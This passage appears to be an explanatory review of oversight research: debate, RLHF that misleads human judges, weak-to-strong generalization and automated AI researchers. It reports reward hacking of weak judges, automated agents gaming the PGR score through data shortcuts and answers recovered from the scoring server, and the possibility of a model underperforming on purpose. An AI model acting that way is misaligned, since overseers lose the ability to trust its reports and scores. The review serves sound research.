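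These results come from only 28 questions, so noise could hide a small benefit from a stronger critic. Selection also only chooses among answers the model already gives, one question at a time, so a trick that works on one problem cannot spread to others. In Kenton's experiment, such tricks spread easily. An adaptive critic may be needed only once the solver has learned such tricks, and Arcadia Alignment expect that harder questions or stronger selection might show a benefit.

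### What a handicapped model keeps

Training can show a difference only if the model has room to improve. Kenton and colleagues ensured this by choosing hard problems. They contrast their design with a parallel experiment by Wells and others (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The training problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems that Qwen could already mostly solve. Wells's team limited the model to 768 tokens of reasoning, a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues believe the limit was meant to leave room for improvement, although it also reduces the compute needed for training.

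The model's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate training produced higher accuracy than one of the two alternatives, training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the answer key, and lower accuracy than the other. The judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. The model's accuracy probably rose anyway because the judge still rejected correct solutions less often than incorrect ones. The comparison of protocols rests on one run of each.

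Limiting a model's reasoning makes it worse at solving problems, but doesn't make its solutions harder to check. In a second set of runs, Wells's team used the 30B model itself as the judge, and at the start it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. So the limit creates room for improvement, but any gap between model and judge has to come from the choice of judge. A model that runs out of space also makes hasty errors that a careful reader can find, whereas an overseer of a superhuman model would have to find the errors that remain after long and competent reasoning.

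Handicapping the model preserves the training pressure to exploit the judge, because the judge's weaknesses are still there to find. But it can make exploiting them more attractive than it would otherwise be. Zhou's models worked with their reasoning suppressed and got about 20% of school arithmetic right. Even training on the correct answers added only three points, so the models could gain much more reward by persuading the judge than by improving their answers. Kenton's model, by contrast, could do better by learning mathematics, and its accuracy improved before the hacking took over. An experiment that handicaps the model should therefore include a run trained on the answer key, to show how much the model could have gained by answering correctly.

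Weakening the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, widens the gap without changing the stronger model. The drawback is that the judge fails because it isn't allowed to think, whereas a person could think about a superhuman proof for a week and still fail to judge it. Another approach is to build particular flaws into the overseer and set how strongly the reward encourages the model to exploit them. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports that scalable oversight techniques could fully compensate for such flaws, using more compute, and that the model needed a stronger incentive before it hacked. This approach gives experimenters exact control, but it tests only the weaknesses they thought of.

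### People with three minutes

All these judges are models, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes answers harder for people to judge. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer QuALITY questions with a supporting argument and one to write programs. Having people score every answer during training would have been too slow and expensive, so they used automatic rewards. For the QuALITY questions, they trained one reward model to imitate human verdicts from Khan's study and another on the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

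Human evaluators judged the model's answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They did not know which version wrote an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. On the story questions, thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. On the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

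| Training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitation of earlier judges | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the models' accuracy hardly changed. Individual evaluators' error rates rose significantly in all three cases (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049). This was not because they tried less, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

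Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and dispute how much of this is due to ordinary RLHF. The software cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before the model in training received them. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified correct answers. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

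Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups, the stories with general preferences, and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared. Some of this was due to the other changes, because with the cuts restored, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but it still did not hack the reward. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen told them that the reward models had no story because Khan's judges had none either, and Wen's team regards limited information as part of a realistic set-up.

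The human error rates still show how badly careful people can judge answers that training has shaped to win approval. They are much weaker evidence that standard RLHF produces such answers, because the model had so little chance of being right that, like Zhou's models, it could increase its reward almost only through persuasion.

Wen's experiment is unusual in combining training pressure with real human errors, but the models had no superior knowledge. On the stories, they were right about half the time on two-option questions that readers without a time limit can answer. The time limit put the judges at a disadvantage, most of which an extra hour with the story would have removed. Wen and colleagues note that they did not study the effect of different time limits or more capable evaluators.

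## Small models supervising large ones

In the training experiments with a weaker judge, a model could try out answers and learn which mistakes the judge let pass. In weak-to-strong experiments, the weaker party instead labels a fixed set of examples, and the stronger model trains on those labels. There is no debate, and no critic helps the weaker party improve its labels.

Researchers hope that the stronger model already has the ability and needs the labels only to learn which task people want done. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative but mistakes sarcasm for praise, and a large model that understands sarcasm trains on its labels. The large model can fit most of the labels by learning to judge whether the reviewer liked the film. It will then classify sarcastic reviews correctly where its supervisor did not, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. But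 it could instead learn to predict the small model's labels, which would fit all of them and reproduce the small model's mistakes.

At OpenAI, Burns and colleagues tested for it in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on the true labels for half of a dataset. This model is the supervisor, and its score on test questions is the floor.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half. A large model, the student, trained on these labels and never saw the true ones.
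3. Another copy of the large model trained on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly closes none of the gap between them and has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, which means they had learned to predict text from large amounts of raw text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The 22 language datasets consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move in a position. In reward modelling, it predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

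| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, by 10 to 20 points |

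On language tasks, Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervises it, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. But in their direct comparison of the two methods, at the widest gap between supervisor and student, plain training recovers only about 25%. The confidence loss therefore added more than the introduction suggests, and plain training worked less well with a very weak supervisor.

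For superhuman models, the trend in PGR as the gap between supervisor and student widens matters more than any one score. On language tasks, PGR rose as students got larger. On chess it fell, and students with much weaker supervisors sometimes found the best move less often than the same models did without any puzzle training.

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers use human judgments today, and plain training did worse on it than on the other tasks. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They did not train a second model against the reward model, as RLHF does, so their results don't show whether a student that predicts preferences well on ordinary replies would also do so on replies from a model trained to score highly on it.

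For chess, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested training through a chain of models. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. With two intermediate models, the performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, especially for the largest students. The method gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. This makes sense, because a chain helps only where supervision works much better across small gaps in model size than across large ones, which was true only of chess.

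### Letting the student disagree

Plain training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its supervisor, even if the supervisor is wrong. The confidence loss also encourages the student to stick to its own answer. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and this one is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability for "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students.

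The formula is equivalent to training towards a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a sarcastic review a 0.7 probability of being positive, while the student gives it 0.2. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.7. With α at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.2 is rounded down to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training slightly lowers the student's prediction instead.

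The calculation is the same if the review is sincere and the supervisor is right, so the student becomes surer of a mistake. The method should therefore help when the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor, which is more likely when the gap between them is wide. This fits the results, where the confidence loss helped most at wide gaps and did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students.

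Setting the threshold requires some knowledge of the answers. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch of examples rounded to 1, because they had balanced their datasets between the two labels. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of 1s from the supervisor's labels. They concede that this balancing is practical only when there are few possible labels, so it could not be used directly for a task such as writing a program.

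Results with open models have been mixed. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion). Llama beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the average gain could be due to chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that the confidence loss also made little difference in the original experiment for models of about these sizes.

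Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried a wider gap in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, training Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2 and, separately, from Qwen-1.8B. The table shows PGR with plain training and then with the confidence loss.

| Supervisor | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% → 61% | 4% → −11% | 21% → 27% |
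| Qwen-1.8B | 45% → 59% | 18% → 33% | 21% → 21% |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss reached 62.2% accuracy, below the supervisor's 64.9%. The same student reached 89.9% when trained on true labels, so it was capable of much more than it learned from the weak labels.

Lang and colleagues propose training the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to each question. When it probably does, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's label. This beat the other methods they tested in all six cases, with PGRs from 15% to 71%. But the estimator learns from true labels on another dataset. For a superhuman model, people could supply such labels only for questions they can answer, so the developers would have to trust that the estimator works on the rest.

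### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues name two disanalogies that may make their results look too good. One is imitation saliency, meaning that superhuman models may imitate human errors more easily than large models imitate the errors of small models.

Even so, the students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which a student that was always right would not do. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy also rose and then fell during training, sometimes well before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

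Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models can fit more complicated patterns. They suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty reproducing another model's errors, at least when it trains on little data. With human labels, larger students could copy errors more than smaller ones, because larger models are probably better at predicting people.

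They then changed the supervisor's errors to see how much the kind of error mattered. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each SciQ question, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor used only some of the numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Random errors follow no pattern, so they tend to cancel out over many examples.

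Another experiment kept the number of wrong labels the same but changed which questions they fell on, and PGR varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner than they copied a small model's errors. People may well make similar errors, since tired readers probably make more mistakes on long texts.

The most extreme version added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's opinion, so that the student could copy the label from the text. PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

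Real human errors are probably easier to predict than a small model's errors and harder to predict than a label written into the question. These experiments don't show where between the two they lie, or how much of the PGR would remain with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues left human supervision to future work and suggested testing whether third graders supervising the strongest models would produce similar results. In Wen's experiment, a reward model imitated human judgments, but the model being trained saw too little of each story to have any hidden knowledge that the labels could elicit.

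Theoretical work shows that a student able to copy its supervisor does not always do so. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study simple classifiers on artificial data. Their student can represent its supervisor exactly, and the supervisor's labels are almost as bad as random guesses. They prove that, under certain conditions, the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy as the number of labels grows. This is possible because the labels carry a weak signal about the correct answers, which the student can learn from enough of them.

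This seems to conflict with the SciQ experiment, where a student that could copy its supervisor barely outperformed it. The student's representation may explain the difference. In Wu and Sahai's model, the feature that determines the right answer stands out more strongly for the student than for the supervisor, while the SciQ student only had more numbers to work with.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways in which a student can surpass its teacher:

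- The teacher has fitted its own training data too closely, and a student with stronger limits on complexity smooths out the resulting errors.
- The student's limits suit the task better than the teacher's do.
- The student learns the easy features of the task from the teacher and gets the hard ones from its own broader pretraining.

Only the third matches the hope behind these experiments. A student can therefore have a positive PGR by averaging out its supervisor's random errors, without knowing anything the supervisor doesn't. That would help if human labellers were careless, but not if they all shared the same misconception.

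### Answers the student may have read

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The large model's pretraining data probably included many questions like those in SciQ along with good answers, so the weak labels may only have had to elicit what the model had already learned.

One sign of leakage is that, on many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after training on thousands of true labels.

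Leakage may be less of a problem for the chess puzzles. GPT-4's pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, whose moves were not always the best ones. Plain training recovered little of the gap on the puzzles when the supervisor was very weak. This is only a hint that leakage helped on the language tasks, because chess differs from them in many other ways.

Burns and colleagues tested the problem more directly with pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. Each student combined a DINO model, which had learned from pictures without category labels, with a simple classifier trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures.

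| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So weak labels can draw out an ability that nobody had demonstrated to the student. But the experiment still favours the student, because pictures of dogs look alike, and a model trained on enough pictures probably groups them together before it gets any labels. A model may not have learned as distinct a concept of a safe research plan.

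In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues examined how the effect depends on pretraining. They used snapshots that developers had saved while pretraining two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each snapshot on a smaller model's labels to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. About the first 15 Pythia snapshots did no better than the smaller model. Accuracy rose in later snapshots, then levelled off.

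The early failures are unsurprising, because a snapshot from the start of pretraining knows too little to count as a strong model. Success depended on how clearly a snapshot's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones. Yao and colleagues measured this by training a simple linear classifier on that activity. The classifier's accuracy predicted the student's later performance better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But training the classifier required true labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman task.

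Yao and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of learning, that a student starting from random settings fails even when it trains on true labels. Pretraining can place the student close enough to the right solution for training on weak labels to bring it nearer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. They conclude that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in language models, though they acknowledge that other theoretical work has produced the effect without pretraining under particular assumptions.

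If this is right, the two disanalogies are hard to separate. Pretraining on human text makes a model good at human-level tasks, which helps the student, but it also teaches the model what people would say, which could make it copy them. Experiments with small supervisors include the first effect but very little of the second.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original procedure, the supervisor learns from the same kind of examples it later labels. But people overseeing a superhuman model would often be labelling material unlike anything they had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

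Researchers trained AlexNet on ordinary pictures and had it label pictures corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the larger model trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet. Results were similar on three sets of real photographs, where the new pictures came from different places or times than the training pictures.

| Pictures | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) |
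|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, familiar to the supervisor | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, from other cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, from another hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap on familiar pictures and an average of 1.8% on the other three sets. The ceilings show that the student could have learned most of these tasks well from true labels.

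The drop was smaller with text. For two pairs of models, PGR was about 20 points lower when the supervisor labelled product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers than when it labelled reviews by familiar ones. A supervisor trained to recognise helpful replies did almost as well at labelling harmless ones as a supervisor trained on harmlessness (22% against 23%). These comparisons favour the unfamiliar case, because its students had more training examples.

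Jeon and colleagues found that several supervisors can do better than one. In their method, the student first trains on the examples that all the supervisors label alike, then trains on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, PGR on the unfamiliar pictures rose to 16%, compared with 10% for averaging their labels, but five sixths of the gap remained. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no true labels. The supervisors differed only in the random numbers that started their training, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how much human experts differ.

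Another option is for people to label only the questions they can answer. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, often including on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Removing the supervisor's errors was therefore not enough to bring out the models' ability on questions too hard for the supervisor.

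### Having the student rewrite the labels

Some methods, such as label refinement, try to improve the labels before the strong model trains on them. In label refinement, the strong model receives some of the supervisor's answers and generates new ones, which become the training data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach.

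These experiments assume that a strong model has several ways of answering and has not yet learned which one people want. Suppose it sometimes answers customers as a careful adviser and sometimes as a pushy salesman, and knows the products equally well in both roles. Its supervisor is a small model that always acts as the adviser but gets facts about the products wrong. The strong model should learn the adviser's manner from the supervisor and keep its own knowledge of the products.

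Training the strong model directly on the supervisor's answers teaches it the intended style, but also some of the supervisor's factual errors. Refinement keeps the facts right because the strong model writes the answers itself. But the supervisor's flawed examples don't fully specify the intended style, so some of the new answers are still in the wrong one. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither the factual errors from direct training nor the style errors from refinement disappear as the amount of data grows.

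They also describe a procedure that does remove both errors in theory. It groups the strong model's own answers by manner and trains the student only on the group that most resembles the supervisor's answers. In a small experiment, they taught GPT-4o mini a persona using labels from four smaller models. Plain training made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but did not fully transfer the persona, while the sorting procedure achieved both.

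That procedure works only if the supervisor's version of the right manner resembles the strong model's version more than any other manner. If the supervisor's errors made a careful adviser look like a salesman, the procedure would pick the wrong group. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where answers are much harder to sort into a few groups.

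Somerstep and colleagues' result does not contradict Wu and Sahai's, because the two start from different assumptions. Wu and Sahai assume that the student's own representation favours the right answer, so the supervisor's errors have little effect. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the supervisor's errors are consistent, so more data only repeats them. Which proof applies to a superhuman model depends on what its human supervisors' errors are like, which neither proof establishes.

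### Choosing a method without the answers

No method has worked best everywhere. In Lang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR by 15 points on the science questions and lowered it by about 15 points on BoolQ. A developer without the true answers would have no obvious way to know whether the loss was raising or lowering PGR.

EleutherAI tried other changes, with similarly inconsistent results. For example, they had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and they dropped the examples where the student's internal activity disagreed most strongly with the labels. They conclude that developers of superhuman models would need test questions with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision can give, to check that the student has learned the right thing.

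Burns and colleagues hope that some checks on the student could work without known correct answers. A student that has learned the intended task should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Its answers should be logically consistent with one another and stay the same when someone rephrases the question. If it already understood the task, training should not have to change it much.

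Consistency checks would catch a student that had learned its supervisor's inconsistent errors. They would be less useful against a student that had learned to predict what people believe, because people are often consistent about their mistakes. People who think sugar makes children hyperactive, for example, will say so however you phrase the question.

These checks also assume that the student is not deliberately underperforming. Burns and colleagues' plan explicitly assumes that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of their own, and so will not deceive their developers. In their experiments, students scored below their ceiling because they failed to learn from poor labels. A model that could recognise such a test might score below its ceiling on purpose, and its PGR would look the same.

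## Automated researchers optimising a weak-to-strong score

Burns and colleagues compared a handful of training methods. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme had AI agents search for better ones, with PGR as the score to raise. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that the agents closed almost the whole gap between supervisor and student. The experiment showed what AI agents can do as researchers. It also optimised PGR much harder than earlier studies had, and so tested whether a high PGR on small models means progress on the problem they represent.

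### The task and the score

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion. Wen's team chose this pair because the gap between them was wide, the supervisor still did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Burns and colleagues had found that plain training recovers little of the gap on this kind of task. Two other tasks were to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct and whether a program was correct. Each task had one set of test questions that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. For mathematics, the second set came from recent competition papers, and for coding it contained harder problems.

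Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods:

- training on all the supervisor's labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- drawing answers out of the student without any labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, and they shared results and code. The researchers removed the true labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

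The researchers gave each agent a different short, vague starting direction, such as "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 454*, 2026). Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

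Some of the 0.97 is probably luck. Agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test questions. Wen's team concedes that this effectively made the test set a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. But this kind of luck can hardly explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

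### One method, step by step

One of the successful methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them.

1. Before any training, the method asks the student which of two replies is better. It does this in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the student leans towards one of them.
2. It estimates how often the supervisor is right on pairs like this one. The clues include the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's leaning survives a change of wording. The method needs no true answers for this. It looks for the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, with the student's leanings as a first guess at the truth.
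3. It combines the two opinions into a new label.
4. The student trains on the new labels. Its improved predictions then go into a second round of estimates, labels and training.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, suppose the supervisor prefers reply A. If s is the student's probability that A is better, and r is the chance that the supervisor is right on such a pair, then

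new probability for A = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)(1 − r))

Suppose the supervisor chooses A, but the student gives A a probability of only 0.3, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on pairs like this. The new probability of A is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39, so the label flips to B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the new probability would be 0.79 and the label would stay A.

The confidence loss also lets the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's, but it gives the student's prediction the same weight on every question, whereas this method sets the weight for each pair. The method still depends on the student's prediction being useful. If the student had given A 0.48 instead of 0.3, the new probability would be 0.58, close to the supervisor's 0.6, and the method would have corrected nothing.

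A stranger method, with a PGR of 0.75, discards half the training examples. It mostly keeps those whose labels are easy to predict from the student's internal representation and match the labels of similar examples. This works if the supervisor's mistakes look like noise to the student, and a half-billion-parameter model's mistakes may well look that way. If the supervisor were a person whose mistakes followed a pattern the student had learned from human text, the same filter would tend to keep the mistakes. So a method can score well because the small model's mistakes look like noise, which also makes that model a poor substitute for a human.

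### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen's team then applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They could adjust each method's settings but not add or remove any part of it. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic puts at double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but harmed performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much worse for programs than for mathematics.

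One method did less well in a production test, where the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using a dataset of helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also calls it the winning one. But Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with a PGR of 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have failed too.

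They attribute the failure to the method's first step. When they asked the untrained base model to choose between two replies, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example with 0.48. They suspect the problem was how they asked, because they only had the model answer A or B in a single word. They might have learned more by having it reason first, or by comparing how probable it found each reply as a whole.

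That is plausible, but a one-word choice had been enough for the four-billion-parameter model. Knowledge that is easy to elicit from a small model may be harder to elicit from a different model on different data, as Burns and colleagues feared would happen with superhuman knowledge. One attempt with one method isn't enough to tell whether that happened here or the question was badly chosen.

A developer can at least detect this failure, because seeing that a model's leanings are weak doesn't require knowing any true answers. If a model leaned strongly in the wrong direction, the developer would have no such warning, and the method would treat the model's errors as knowledge and overrule a supervisor who was right.

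### High scores without a supervisor

On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents also found ways to raise the score without using the supervisor. The mathematics data contained several solutions to each problem, and the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could do well by marking that answer right and the others wrong. In the coding data, some models had written more correct programs than others, and an agent learned to group the programs by the model that seemed to have written them. Agents also ran programs to see whether they worked, and recovered some hidden answers from the scoring server.

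Wen's team had tried to prevent shortcuts by taking programs from many models and balancing the correct and incorrect ones at each level of difficulty. Nobody on the team predicted the shortcuts that the agents found, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using shortcuts.

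Some of these tricks are good ways of finding the right answer. Running a program is a good way to check whether it works, but it doesn't show how to supervise a model whose work nobody can test. PGR gives a method that runs the program as much credit as one that would work without testing. Taking the most common answer works when wrong answers are scattered, but fails when the models that wrote the solutions share a misconception, and on a superhuman task nobody would know which case applied.

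Shortcuts based on patterns in the data also passed the out-of-distribution tests, which were designed to differ from the training data. These tests changed the questions but probably not how the researchers collected the answers. If the same models write solutions to easy and hard problems, the models that are more reliable on the easy problems can also be more reliable on the hard ones. An out-of-distribution test catches a method that depends on something the test changes, but the researchers had to choose those changes before they knew what the agents would exploit.

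This is why Wen's team used chat preferences, where such tricks had not worked, for the main search and kept mathematics and coding for checking the results. A method developed on chat data is unlikely to rely on a trick that works only on mathematics problems, so the 0.94 is better evidence of a general method than the 0.97. But it comes from the same two models, and the mathematics and coding tasks, like the chat task, are two-way choices with an answer key.

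### How far a held-out test reaches

In August 2026, some of the same researchers ran a broader follow-up experiment without weak labels. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The experiment is relevant here because it directly measured how far gains on one test carry over to another.

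In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), one team of agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the distance on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three more teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on the benchmark they optimised for, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on the jailbreak benchmarks they had not seen.

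When the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, the results carried over much better. For all ten faults, the winning method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This supports the suggestion Wen's team made in April that agents should search on several datasets instead of one.

But methods with higher scores didn't always produce better behaviour. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points in the ranking and tested each with Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations. On deception, where a lower score is better, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers say eight methods are too few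 to settle whether behaviour stops improving halfway up the ranking. If the same pattern holds for weak-to-strong methods, the difference between a PGR of 0.78 and 0.97 may matter little outside the test.

The August experiment also included a case closer to the real problem, in which a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The search ran on the large model itself, so the solution did not have to transfer from a tiny model, as the April method did.

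Searching on the large model requires a score to guide the search. Here Petri supplied both that score and the final figure of 65%. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only the ten faults they were trying to fix. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that combines many benchmarks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why more held-out tests cannot close this gap entirely. They distinguish the true task, which developers want a model to do, from the training proxy, an easier task that developers can train it on. Measuring how well skill at the proxy carries over requires someone who can mark the true task. A held-out dataset with an answer key is therefore another proxy. A method that passes several such tests is less likely to depend on a quirk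 of any one, but this can't rule out a quirk they all share, such as having questions that people can answer.

Anthropic's plan for weak-to-strong methods runs into this difficulty. The April experiment used a task with a clear score so that agents could tell when they were making progress. Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many domains could then train agents to judge research that has no such score, for example whether a project is well planned. Bowkis and colleagues think a step like that could be justified either by a theory good enough to predict how training generalises or by a better way to evaluate the hard task directly. Without one of these, developers would have to judge the method by its record on tasks with answer keys, which would not distinguish a sound method from one that earned the same record through a shortcut.

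## Flaws planted on purpose

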